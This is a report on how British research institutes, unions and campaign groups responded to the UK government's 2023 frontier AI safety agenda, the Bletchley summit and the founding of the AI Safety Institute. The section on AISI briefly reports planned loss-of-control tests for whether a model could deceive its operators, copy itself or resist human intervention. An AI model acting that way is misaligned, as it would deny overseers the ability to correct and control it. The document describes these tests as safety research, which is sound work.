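# How British research institutes and civil society responded to the UK's focus on frontier AI safety

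## The institutes and the UK's move to frontier AI safety in 2023

In 2023 the UK government made the risks of the most capable AI models the centre of its AI policy. Between April and November it turned a new technology taskforce towards safety research, held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a state body that tests advanced models. The government called these models "frontier AI", and the priority it gave to their risks over the risks of AI in general can be called the frontier focus. Britain also had research institutes, professional bodies and campaign groups with their own views on AI. Many of them worked on present harms, meaning harms from systems already in use, such as discrimination, unfair dismissal by software, surveillance and fraud. Two institutes featured repeatedly in what followed, and they had very different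 relationships with the government.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute

The Ada Lovelace Institute is an independent research body. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds research on education, welfare and justice, established it in early 2018 with a commitment of £5 million over five years. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Our funders*, the foundation's partners included the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Wellcome Trust, the trade body techUK and the Alan Turing Institute, so the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes have had ties from the beginning. Nuffield still funds the Ada Lovelace Institute, which has also received some money from the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a public body, and from Luminate and the Health Foundation.

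The Ada Lovelace Institute does research and policy work on how data and AI affect people. On its *About* page, the institute states that its mission is to make data and AI "work for people and society", and that it starts from the kind of society it wants rather than the kind of technology. Its objectives for 2025–28, listed on the Nuffield Foundation's *Ada Lovelace Institute (Ada)* page, emphasise the public sector but also include companies' incentives to manage AI risks.

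The Alan Turing Institute is the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, UCL and Warwick) founded it in 2015 with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder, according to C2D3's *The Alan Turing Institute*. It covered only data science until 2017, when the government had AI added to its remit, according to EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), a five-yearly assessment by an independent panel. The Turing is legally a charity and a company with its own trustees. Its work ranges from Arctic sea-ice forecasts to air traffic control, and a dozen government departments have put its 2019 guidance on AI ethics into practice. Its partners include the Ministry of Defence, MI5 and the intelligence agency GCHQ.

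Most of the Alan Turing Institute's money is public. EPSRC provides a core grant of £15 million a year, which covers rent, management and part of the research, and the institute also receives other public grants and contracts. Government grants and contracts made up about 72% of its income in the year to March 2023, the last full financial year before the summit, and about 76% (£37.1 million of £49 million) in the year to March 2025, based on figures in the Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE*.

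"Civil society" usually means organisations outside government and business. The term fits the Ada Lovelace Institute well but the Turing rather badly, though this does not make the Turing an arm of the state. The panel that reviewed the Turing for EPSRC wrote that a national institute should be independent and impartial, with a clearly defined role towards government. It also found no agreed account of how the Turing related to the Ada Lovelace Institute or to AISI.

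The Alan Turing Institute's public funder has pressed it to change direction. In 2026 EPSRC's parent body, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), published the results of a midterm review of the institute. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reports that the panel judged value for money "not yet satisfactory" and recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. By 30 November reviewers saw "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

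### From the White Paper to the Frontier AI Taskforce

The government had begun 2023 with a different plan. On 29 March it presented *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) to Parliament as a White Paper, a formal statement of intended policy. The paper set out five principles for AI in every part of the economy: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and get redress. Existing regulators would apply the principles within their own fields, such as medicines or data protection. There would be no new AI regulator and, at first, no new law. Ministers expected to require regulators by law to have "due regard" to the principles later, but only if monitoring showed a need for it.

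The UK government reasoned that the risk of AI depends on how people use it. Using a chatbot to summarise a long article, for example, carries different risks from using the same technology to give medical advice. The government therefore argued that rules should apply to the setting in which people use AI, and that rigid legislation might hold back innovation. The frontier focus started instead with the model and what it could do before anyone had built a product on it. The government ran both approaches and never presented the second as a replacement for the first.

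The Foundation Model Taskforce, which carried out the UK's move to frontier AI safety, began with largely economic aims. Ministers announced it in March and gave it £100 million on 24 April. A foundation model is a general model, such as GPT-4, on which many different products are built. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* set out plans for "sovereign" British capability, wide adoption, and pilot projects in public services within six months. It included safety mainly as a way to give businesses and the public the confidence to adopt the technology. The funding was more than six times the Turing's yearly core grant, although start-up money and an annual grant are not strictly comparable.

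On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair of its AI Foundation Model Taskforce. The announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, now made safety research before the summit a "key focus". By then, AI companies had promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models for research. This was the beginning of what people in later disputes called pre-release access, which is permission for an outside body to test a model before the company releases it.

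On 7 September the Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth explained why in its first progress report (2023). A system that approaches human ability at writing software could make cyberattacks worse, he wrote, and one that gets better at modelling biology could increase biological threats. Somebody neutral had to test for these risks, or the companies would be "marking their own homework". When Hogarth arrived in June, he wrote, the responsible department employed one researcher on frontier AI. Eleven weeks later it had a team with more than 50 years of collective experience.

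The Taskforce's choice of advisers and first partners suggests that it prioritised security and technical safety. Three of the seven members of its advisory board held posts in intelligence or national security, and two were AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. The other two were a practising doctor and Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit. Most of the first outside partners worked on technical safety or cybersecurity, though one, the Collective Intelligence Project, was to help develop "social evaluations" of models. Neither the Ada Lovelace Institute nor the Turing was among these first partners.

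### The summit and the reasons for its scope

In September UKTN (2023), a technology news site, reported a government definition for the summit that limited frontier AI to very capable foundation models whose abilities could "severely threaten public safety and global security". The October definition, in the introduction to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), omitted this threat and described frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Under this definition a model qualifies by its capabilities, whether or not anyone has shown it to be dangerous, and the threshold rises as the technology improves. In 2023 it mainly covered large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard.

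The summit would concentrate on two kinds of risk from frontier AI. One was misuse, such as using a model to help with a biological attack or a cyberattack. The other was loss of control, where an advanced system no longer acts in line with human values and intentions. Ministers said the summit could also cover a few specialised systems with dangerous capabilities.

The UK government explained publicly why the summit would focus on frontier AI. It said that models many times more powerful might appear soon, that even their developers found it hard to predict what they could do, and that no international discussion matched the urgency of the issue. It considered bias, discrimination, misinformation and mass automation important too, but said that other processes already dealt with them and that the summit would duplicate that work. These processes were the OECD, the Council of Europe and the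 G7's Hiroshima process abroad, and the White Paper at home. The government also limited the summit to around 100 participants to keep the discussion small and focused. To hear from more people, it partnered on four official events beforehand, one of them with the Turing.

This argument relies on a division of labour, so it is only as strong as the arrangements for the other half of the work. In the UK, those arrangements were a set of principles, with no powers from an Act of Parliament to make companies follow them. Ministers did not plan to change this quickly. The Institute for Government (2023) quoted Prime Minister Rishi Sunak as saying, a week before the summit, that the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

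*Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, acknowledged that some experts thought some of the risks it focused on were overstated. It concluded that the uncertainty called for more research.

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November. On the first day, Britain published the Bletchley Declaration, an agreement by the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China (James and Suleiman, 2023, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, Reuters). Its signatories recognised risks from frontier AI and agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of them. They also affirmed that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems (*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*). The declaration created no regulator or penalties. Separately, companies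 at the summit agreed to support independent testing of their next models.

Ministers told Parliament a week after the summit that participants had gone beyond its narrow agenda to discuss disinformation and the way AI can amplify existing inequalities (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The participants had disagreed about which risks should come first, but had noted that work on frontier AI did not exclude work on existing harms.

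### What AISI was founded to do

On 2 November the Taskforce became AISI, with Hogarth still in the chair. (The body has been the AI Security Institute since February 2025, as it notes on AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024).) Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three functions:

- to develop and carry out evaluations of advanced AI systems;
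- to drive basic research on AI safety;
- to help information pass, on a voluntary basis, between governments, companies, researchers and the public.

Model evaluation means testing what a model can do or be made to do, separately from the products and settings in which people use it. AISI's early evaluations would "likely" cover four areas. These included "dual-use" capabilities, which might help a criminal or an attacker, for example with large-scale disinformation campaigns. They also included the strength of companies' safeguards on their models, and loss of control. Tests for loss of control would look for signs that a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or resist human intervention.

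The remaining area was societal impacts, which included privacy harms, biased outputs, effects on democracy and systemic discrimination. The UK government said that this work would build on earlier work by the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Turing and others. Some of the testing would happen after release and draw on usage data and incident reports, because these harms depend on how people use a system. The founding document described AISI's task as building "sociotechnical infrastructure". The sociotechnical view is that an AI system's effects depend on the people and institutions around it as well as on the technology.

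The UK government was more direct in its launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. It said AISI would explore "all the risks", from social harms "like bias and misinformation" to the unlikely but extreme case of humanity losing control of AI completely. Ministers repeated nearly the same words to Parliament on 9 November. The government had left bias and misinformation out of the summit's main agenda, but as the summit closed it included them in the remit of the resulting institute. Anyone who later argued that AISI should study discrimination could cite the launch announcement.

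This promise was not very firm. The list of evaluations was qualified with the word "likely", and AISI could adjust its activities within its mission, which was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. A test for bias fits that mission less easily than a test for help with a cyberattack. In the foreword, technology secretary Michelle Donelan mentioned both risks that "already manifest as harms to people today" and others whose existence was "more contentious", but did not rank them.

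AISI's limits were more clearly defined than its priorities. It was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and took no responsibility for decisions to release one. Its access to models depended on pledges by the companies. The government offered to maintain the Taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding each year until the end of the decade, as long as it was still needed. The Turing welcomed the new body on the day it launched.

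### Two kinds of concern, and three ways to respond

People who work mainly on present harms study systems that already affect someone, such as a rejected job applicant or a wrongly flagged claimant, and tend to look to law, regulators and redress. Those who work mainly on extreme future risks study what more capable models might do, and want testing before release because the worst outcomes could be impossible to undo. Many accept that both problems are real but disagree about which should get the attention and money. In Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, experts objected to "catastrophic but speculative risks" taking precedence over harms the technology was already causing.

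A British institute or campaign group could respond in three ways. It could oppose the frontier focus as a distraction from people AI was already hurting. It could join the effort by advising ministers, lending staff or working with AISI on its tests. Or it could try to widen the focus, accepting that frontier models needed scrutiny while arguing that the same programme should cover discrimination, employment and the products built on those models. An organisation could do more than one of these at once, and its staff could publicly take positions that it did not.

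## The Ada Lovelace Institute's case for a broad meaning of safety

The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the government's new spending on AI safety but argued that "safety" should cover more than the harms of frontier AI. It commented directly on the summit on 7 September 2023, the day the Taskforce added "frontier" to its name. In *Seizing the ‘AI moment’* (2023), Matt Davies and Michael Birtwistle of the institute advised ministers that AI safety was "not an established term" and that the summit should define it broadly.

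### Four kinds of harm

Davies and Birtwistle sorted the harms of AI into four groups:

- **Accidental harms** happen when a system fails or acts in ways nobody expected. A self-driving car crashes, for example, or software discriminates when it sifts job applications.
- **Misuse harms** happen when people use a system maliciously, such as by generating misinformation with ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney.
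- **Supply chain harms** come from the making of AI. They include poor labour practices, environmental damage, and improper use of personal data or other people's intellectual property.
- **Structural harms** happen when AI changes social, political or economic systems, for example by concentrating a market in a few companies. Misinformation belongs here too, once there is enough of it to weaken democratic institutions.

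The groups describe how a harm comes about, so one system can belong in all of them. Davies and Birtwistle mentioned job-sifting software only as a source of accidental harm, but the example can be extended. Suppose an employer buys a program that ranks applicants by their CVs. The program has learned from past hiring decisions and marks women down, which nobody intended (accidental). A manager sets it to screen out people who look like trade union members (misuse). Its developer trained it on CVs that people had uploaded for another purpose, and paid workers very little to label them (supply chain). Most large employers then buy the same program, so an applicant it ranks badly is turned away almost everywhere (structural). A standard fairness test might catch only the first of these problems.

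Extreme risks also fit the scheme. A biological attack planned with a model's help counts as misuse, and loss of control counts as a system acting in ways nobody expected. The government's two summit priorities, which mainly covered the most capable models, therefore fell within two of the four groups.

Davies and Birtwistle also argued that how harms are ranked depends on who ranks them. Deepfake pornography overwhelmingly hurts women, and bad labour practices in the supply chain mostly hurt low-income workers in the Global South. They asked, "Safety for whom, and from what?" They called governing AI a sociotechnical challenge, and wanted consumer groups, trade unions and organisations of marginalised people to take part in the summit and any institutions that followed.

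### The arguments against a narrow scope

Davies and Birtwistle compared AI with medicine, food and air travel. In those fields, they wrote, "safety" is about whether the public can trust a whole system, and it protects things people value, such as affordable food. They argued that AI safety should have a similarly broad meaning because AI was becoming part of the country's digital infrastructure.

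The institute developed the analogy in *Mission critical* (2023), a policy briefing for the week of the summit. It paired each kind of AI harm with a similar harm in another industry and a rule that addresses it. Limits on radiation exposure protect workers at nuclear sites (supply chain). Drug companies must give evidence that a medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it (accidental). Banks must monitor transactions and report suspicious ones, which makes money laundering harder (misuse). Gas and electricity produce greenhouse gases even when everything works as intended, so the energy regulator Ofgem runs schemes for renewable power and heat (structural). The institute used these cases to reject the claim that AI was too new and complex to regulate yet.

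The examples show that other industries have broad regulation, but they are weaker evidence that "safety" itself is a broad word. The Civil Aviation Authority, for instance, lists safety standards and fair treatment of passengers as separate aims. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, by two University of York researchers (Fearnley and Habli, 2025), compared the institute's four harms with the usual definition in safety engineering, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. It concluded that systemic injustice and existential risk are both later additions to that meaning. Supporters of the frontier focus therefore cannot claim the traditional definition either. Fearnley and Habli took no side on whether the wider meaning is progress. They wrote that it encourages people to look at more of a system's effects, but that a word that covers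 everything stops being useful.

Davies and Birtwistle accepted "frontier" as "convenient shorthand" but pointed out that there was no agreed way to tell whether a model qualified, and that a frontier moves by definition. Some people in the industry had claimed that no model then in use was a frontier model. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported that four AI companies, when they launched an industry body in July, defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, which would exclude any model already in use. Andrew Strait, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, complained on social media that such a "moving-target term" left existing models out of governance.

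The government's definition partly met this complaint because it included models that *match* the best of the day, but the threshold still moved as models improved. Nicole Wheeler, a biosecurity researcher at the University of Birmingham, thought the summit's focus was appropriate but shared the concern. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the UK AI Safety Summit*, a collection of comments for journalists, she warned that restrictions on a capable model might loosen as soon as a more advanced one appeared. A moving threshold is a serious problem for a law but matters much less for a research team, whose job may well be to study the newest models.

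Davies and Birtwistle also argued that risk depends on where people use a system as well as on how capable it is. A system far behind the frontier can do unexpected damage in a new setting, especially if nobody has tested it there or consulted the people affected. A laboratory test of a model's reliability leaves out most of this. The government had said much the same in its White Paper, so the institute was partly holding ministers to their own reasoning. But capability does limit some harms. A weak model cannot give expert help with a biological weapon in any setting, and the summit's organisers had this kind of risk in mind. Davies and Birtwistle wrote only that risk does not *simply* grow with capability, which is consistent with this limit.

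The UK government accepted a broad definition of AI safety but kept the scope of its two-day summit narrow, so its disagreement with the institute was now more about the agenda than the definition. In its introduction to the summit, the government described AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether physical, psychological or economic. This was close to what the institute wanted. But the summit would still focus on misuse and loss of control, and Birtwistle told Tech Monitor, a technology news site, that he was concerned the government had narrowed the remit.

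### "Regulating AI in the UK"

The institute had first set out its four kinds of harm on 18 July, in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023). Most of the report examined the other half of government policy, the White Paper's plan to have existing regulators apply five principles. The institute assessed the plan against three tests and made 18 recommendations.

The first test, coverage, was whether the principles would reach the whole economy. No regulator comprehensively monitored recruitment and employment, and oversight was patchy in education, policing and benefits. The institute recommended that ministers consider an AI ombudsman to help people with complaints. It also asked them to rethink parts of a data protection bill then before Parliament that would have allowed software alone to make more decisions about people.

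The institute's second test was capability. It argued that regulators needed a legal duty to take account of the principles, much more money, and possibly a common set of powers. These might include powers over developers before a product reached the public, since many regulators could act only once somebody was using or selling it.

The third test was urgency. The institute wanted Parliament to make time for a law on foundation models as soon as possible, and wanted developers to be required to report to government.

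The institute had commissioned the law firm AWO to assess how well existing law would protect people in three hypothetical cases. In the first, an employer used AI to manage shifts. AWO thought a regulator was unlikely to prevent the harm, and that it would be impractical for workers to enforce what rights they had. In the second, a lender analysed biometric data to assess a mortgage application. The applicant would struggle to discover the harm, but could complain to a free financial ombudsman. In the third, a chatbot advised benefits claimants, and AWO thought a regulator was very unlikely to step in. These are lawyers' judgements on hypothetical cases, so they do not show how often such harms occur. They support the point about context, because people's protection depended heavily on the industry involved.

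The institute could also point to a national survey it ran with the Alan Turing Institute, in which 62% of people said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI.

### Shared tools and scarce resources

Davies and Birtwistle welcomed government investment in understanding the newest models, because much leading industry research was opaque and the public needed independent alternatives. They wrote that the choice between present and extreme risks "need not be a zero-sum game", and that testing before release, more accountability for companies and public involvement in decisions would help with both.

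This claim works best for legal powers, because one reporting law could serve people with different worries. In the briefing that accompanied *Regulating AI in the UK*, the institute proposed that developers tell the government when they begin a large training run and share information about training data, internal audits and supply chains. Notice of a training run would warn officials that a more capable model was coming. Information about training data could help a regulator look for bias, or for personal data that a company should not have used.

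The institute's case for a broad meaning of safety works less well for the tests themselves. Testers find out whether a model could help with a weapon by questioning it directly, and the UK government said that only governments could run national security evaluations because these need very sensitive knowledge. A tester checking whether job-sifting software discriminates needs the program as the employer has set it up and records of who applied and who got through, neither of which comes with early access to the underlying model. The institute later observed in *Safety first?* that bodies like AISI had mostly come to test models rather than products in use.

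*Mission critical* compared the Taskforce's £100 million, committed over 18 months, with the annual budgets of seven regulators. Spread evenly, that was about £67 million a year, more than the rail and road regulator's £36 million but less than the other six budgets, which ranged from £90 million for nuclear regulation to £154 million for the communications regulator Ofcom. The comparison is loose because the Taskforce was not a regulator. It is more telling that the government had given frontier safety a budget but had not yet costed the central support it had promised regulators under the White Paper, its plan for present harms.

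Ministers' attention and Parliament's time were also limited, and the institute called parliamentary time "a scarce resource" in its July recommendations. Davies and Birtwistle warned that a narrow definition would direct resources only to speculative problems, a warning that makes little sense unless the two agendas compete for them. Their claim is sound as advice on designing institutions and laws, but it was too hopeful as a description of how a government spends a given year.

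Some people who worry about extinction saw the same competition but thought their own work was at risk. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, quoted the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted separate names for stopping AI from killing everyone and for making sure that banks' AI lends fairly. Yudkowsky guessed that some researchers on bias were broadening the term to end work on extinction. Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, added that no single agency has the capacity to deal with every effect of AI, and that disputes about diversity could make work on bioweapons a partisan issue.

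Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied in the same article that the term had always been broad and that Britain had narrowed it.

Albergotti's objection about overload only partly applies to the Ada Lovelace Institute. A broad definition of safety does not require one body to do everything, and the institute's July plan spread the work across many regulators, each with its own field. But the institute also wanted the Taskforce and the summit to adopt the broad definition, and the objection is reasonable in their case.

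### What the institute asked of the summit

As the summit met, Birtwistle made a different argument in a statement to the Science Media Centre. Starting from the government's premise, he reasoned that if AI was going to transform society, people should expect rules like those for other technologies of similar consequence, and it made sense to start on them now. In response to the government's refusal to "rush to regulate", he said, "We do not need better evidence to justify the regulation of AI," and pointed to more than a decade of research on its effects. He wanted companies to make detailed commitments on all AI harms, "not just those at the frontier", and governments to publish roadmaps to regulation.

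That research is a good reason to regulate discrimination or misuse of data. It gives less guidance on capabilities nobody has yet observed, and the government's case for more study was stronger there.

Over the summer and autumn the institute had made five main requests of the summit. The results were mixed:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| A broad definition of AI safety | Partly met: broad on paper, while the main focus stayed on misuse and loss of control |
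| Attention to systems behind the frontier | Largely unmet in the formal programme |
| A real role for civil society and affected people | Partly met: a few groups attended, but without a formal role in setting policy |
| Testing and openness from developers | Partly met, through voluntary commitments |
| A clear path to binding law with penalties | Not met |

The summit's discussions went further than its agenda. According to the chairs' summaries in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), one of the first day's eight roundtables, on the integration of frontier AI into society, called for evaluations that recognise the real-world context of a model's use. This was close to the institute's own argument. Another roundtable, chaired by technology secretary Michelle Donelan, concluded that companies' policies "don't replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate".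 The government published these summaries as chair of the summit and said they were not UK policy.

The formal texts were more cautious. The Bletchley Declaration recognised that fairness, bias mitigation and privacy needed attention (a passage quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI*), but in the same sentence it welcomed work on them in "existing fora". The UK Government wrote in its closing statement as chair that participants had found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing".

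It is hard to say how much the institute contributed to this shift. *Mission critical* noted that the focus had already "broadened somewhat" in the weeks before the summit, and many others had also pressed for a broader focus. Participants at the 24 official events before the summit raised disinformation, bias and threats to jobs, and the UK government then described AISI's planned work as covering risks raised in those discussions. The institute also co-edited the report on the AI Fringe, a separate series of events that took the discussion beyond frontier models. It attended the summit and, on the first day, signed a joint statement by civil society participants calling for regulation of harms that AI was already causing.

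In August 2025 the institute proposed five tests for a future UK AI bill, one of which concerned who decides what "safe AI" means, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

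## The open letter and the statement from inside the Bletchley summit

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Rishi Sunak calling the event a "missed opportunity". On 1 November, twelve participating organisations and experts, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, released a statement that they called a communique. Both groups wanted the government to pay more attention to present harms. The letter's signatories mainly asked to be included in the discussion, while the summit participants mainly asked for laws.

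### The open letter

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), Open Rights Group and Connected by Data coordinated the letter. The TUC brings together 48 unions with about 5.5 million members, Open Rights Group campaigns for privacy and free expression online, and Connected by Data campaigns for communities to have a say in decisions about data and AI. Connected by Data also hosted a private meeting in the week before the summit, where participants, mostly civil society organisations, discussed how the government had framed the event and what "safety" meant (Hollis, *Connected Conversation*, 2023).

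Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* named many of the signatories. They included British unions such as Unite, Unison and Prospect, and international federations such as the International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million members. Amnesty International, Liberty, Big Brother Watch and Privacy International also signed. Other signatories included Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, and Tabitha Goldstaub, who had chaired the AI Council, a former expert committee that advised the government. Mozilla, the Open Data Institute and the AI Now Institute, a US research group that studies the power of large technology companies, signed as well.

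The figure of "more than 100" includes people as well as organisations. The headline of the TUC's press release listed "organisations, experts and campaigners", but the release's first sentence described them as more than 100 civil society organisations, and Computer Weekly repeated that claim.

The signatories said the summit had "marginalised" the workers and communities most affected by AI, and had involved civil society only in a "selective and limited" way. They also described it as "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks, when millions of people were already living with the harms of AI. Their examples were workers fired by an algorithm, borrowers profiled by identity or postcode, biometric surveillance, and predictive policing, which uses software to forecast crime. They added that a handful of big companies were squeezing out small businesses and artists.

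The two charges are connected, because the signatories also objected that the companies building frontier systems were helping to shape the rules for them. A government advised mainly by people who build models will hear mostly about models, while someone who has lost a job to a scheduling program would probably raise different problems.

The letter made only one real demand, that a wide range of experts, and the communities most exposed to harm, should have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in the work that followed. The signatories proposed no law, regulator or budget. The size of the coalition may explain this, since unions, privacy campaigners and technology organisations can agree that they should be heard more easily than they can agree on a bill. Having a single demand also limited how the government could respond, because by 30 October it was very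 late to change the guest list.

The signatories also did not ask the government to abandon its work on frontier AI. They argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", but did not explain how. Like the Ada Lovelace Institute's similar claim, this argument is more convincing for laws and regulators than for tests of dangerous capabilities.

Sunak had defended the summit's focus four days earlier, in a speech at the Royal Society. Computer Weekly quoted him as saying that existential risk was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", but that the consequences would be incredibly serious if it came about. He was arguing from the size of the harm and had already conceded that it might be unlikely, so calling the risk speculative does not refute his argument. The letter's better point was about what the government was neglecting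 in the meantime.

The letter was blunt but fairly formal, and its organisers were harsher in their accompanying press statements. Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, said that "tech bros and politicians" should not be the only people shaping the future of AI. Abby Burke of Open Rights Group said that the government had "bungled" an opportunity for leadership by concentrating on "future, apocalyptic risks". Computer Weekly attributed this phrase to the letter, but it was Burke's. She also argued that British public bodies were using automated decisions that exposed people to error and bias "on a massive scale", so ministers were responsible for some of the harms they had left off the main agenda.

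### Who was inside

The UK government published a list of confirmed attendees, which it last updated on the eve of the summit. It names 46 bodies under academia and civil society, 40 companies and other industry organisations, 27 governments besides the UK's, and seven multilateral organisations such as UNESCO.

By number, industry did not outnumber academia and civil society. But many of the 46 were universities or learned societies, and one was the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body chaired by Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute were also on the list.

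The government had invited people concerned about present harms and people concerned about extreme risks. The AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, were there from the first group, and the Centre for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute were there from the second. The list included no trade unions and none of the letter's three organisers. Amnesty International, Liberty and Privacy International were also missing from it.

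The list supports the charge that the government excluded workers and rights campaigners, but not that it excluded critics of the frontier focus in general. Mozilla and the AI Now Institute had signed the letter and were also on the list. The list does not show how many people each organisation sent, which sessions they attended or who got to speak.

### The communique from the participants

Seven organisations and five individuals signed the communique, which the Ada Lovelace Institute published on the summit's first day. The organisations were the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RealML and Responsible AI UK. The individuals were Alondra Nelson, Camille François, Chinasa T. Okolo, Deborah Raji and Marietje Schaake, all affiliated with American universities or research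 institutes. The signatories were a much smaller and more specialised group than those of the letter, and included no unions.

The participants' complaint about the summit's scope was close to the letter's. They accepted that fears about frontier models "may have motivated the Summit", but pointed to software already in use that manages workers' pay, decides who gets benefits, identifies people at borders and in schools, or influences a medical diagnosis. They said there was a decade of evidence about the harms such software causes.

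The participants were far more specific than the letter's signatories about what governments should do. They wanted governments to first enforce the laws that already applied to AI, then pass new ones. The new laws would require independent tests of AI systems at every stage of development and use, give people redress and settle who was legally liable when things went wrong. The participants also wanted regulators to be able to impose penalties. They rejected voluntary measures as a substitute for regulation, and cited medicine, cars and aerospace as industries where safety rules had helped innovation.

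The participants then set out three priorities for international work and for any new institutes that came out of the summit. Sunak had announced his plan for AISI the week before, so the advice clearly applied to it.

The participants wanted researchers to study AI where people use it. Safety was "more than a purely scientific endeavour to be studied in lab settings", they wrote, because AI works within institutions and relationships of power. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to summarise claims. A laboratory test can measure how often the summaries are wrong, but researchers would have to study the office to learn whether busy staff notice the errors and whether claimants have any way to correct them. The participants also wanted researchers to ask whether AI was the right tool for a task at all. Testing the model alone can't answer that question, because the decision to use AI has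 already been assumed.

Another priority was independence from industry. The government had created AISI partly so that companies would not mark their own homework. The participants wrote that companies must not "assign and mark" it. The word "assign" matters because a state body may do all the marking and still depend on companies to decide which models it sees, when, and in what form. The participants wanted regulators and researchers to set the terms of access instead, which went well beyond AISI's voluntary arrangements.

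Finally, the participants thought the evidence already justified compulsory transparency and testing, and that governments should not delay these because other areas needed more research. Sunak had asked in his speech how anyone could write laws for something "we don't yet fully understand", but he was thinking of the newest models, while the participants were mainly concerned with systems already in use. Their argument is incomplete, though, because a law that requires testing needs tests that work, and tests for frontier models were still at an early stage.

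The most surprising signatory is the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. It joined the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute in asking governments to deal with harms that AI was already causing. This was compatible with the think tank's own concerns, because independent testing and legal liability would also apply to frontier models, and the participants described action on present harms as "critical groundwork" for more distant risks.

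This is good evidence, though from a single case, that the two concerns could lead to the same laws, as the Ada Lovelace Institute had argued in September. The communique did not discuss spending, so it does not show whether they would lead to the same spending. The Centre for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute did not sign, though perhaps nobody asked them to.

The communique has the tone of a policy submission, without the letter's anger. Even so, the participants said that governments must do better than "today's discussions suggest". They also agreed with the open letter about exclusion, describing themselves as "a limited few" who could not speak for all the communities affected by AI and asking for more voices from outside the Global North.

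### Amba Kak's remarks on the second day

The second day had a separate, shorter guest list. Sunak chaired the session at which nine AI companies and a group of like-minded governments reached their agreement on testing. Amba Kak, the executive director of the AI Now Institute, spoke that day to government leaders and company executives. An item published by the AI Now Institute described Kak as one of only three civil society representatives "at the summit table". The official list had 46 bodies, and the difference between the two figures may explain why both sides could feel that the facts supported them.

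In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) focused on the companies' economic power, arguing that a few firms hold the data, computing power, talent and capital that large models need. Kak said people at the summit spoke as if models would inevitably grow larger and more capable, but each increase in size makes developers more dependent on those same firms, such as Nvidia for chips, or Amazon, Google and Microsoft for cloud computing. On this argument, a safety policy that assumes this growth could strengthen the companies it is meant to check. Kak warned that the result would be bad for innovation, security and democracy, and would create single points of failure in the financial system.

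The letter's signatories and the participants had each given this one sentence. Kak made it the main subject, in front of the executives concerned, and added that those with "direct conflicts of interest" should not drive the discussion.

Kak welcomed the agreement on testing before release but called it fragile until it became law. Kak said testers would need access, money and legal protection, and there had to be consequences when they found something wrong. Kak also asked what would happen to systems already on the market, and wanted those scrutinised too.

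### Whether the two institutes signed the letter

Reports differ on whether the Alan Turing Institute signed the open letter. The British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI* listed the institute as a signatory, along with Amnesty International and Consumers International. The organisers instead referred to "individuals associated to" the AI Council, the Turing and the British Computing Society. That wording appears in the TUC's release, Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* and Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* for Connected by Data.

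The Turing almost certainly did not sign the letter, although some people with ties to it signed on their own behalf. The organisers' wording is much better evidence than the British Safety Council's article, because the organisers collected the signatures and had every reason to advertise the support of the national institute for AI if they had it. The article also wrongly names the AI Council as a signatory, probably because Goldstaub, its former chair, signed as an individual. The council itself was defunct by then. Mistaking the signatures of people associated with a body for that of the body itself would also explain why the article lists the Turing.

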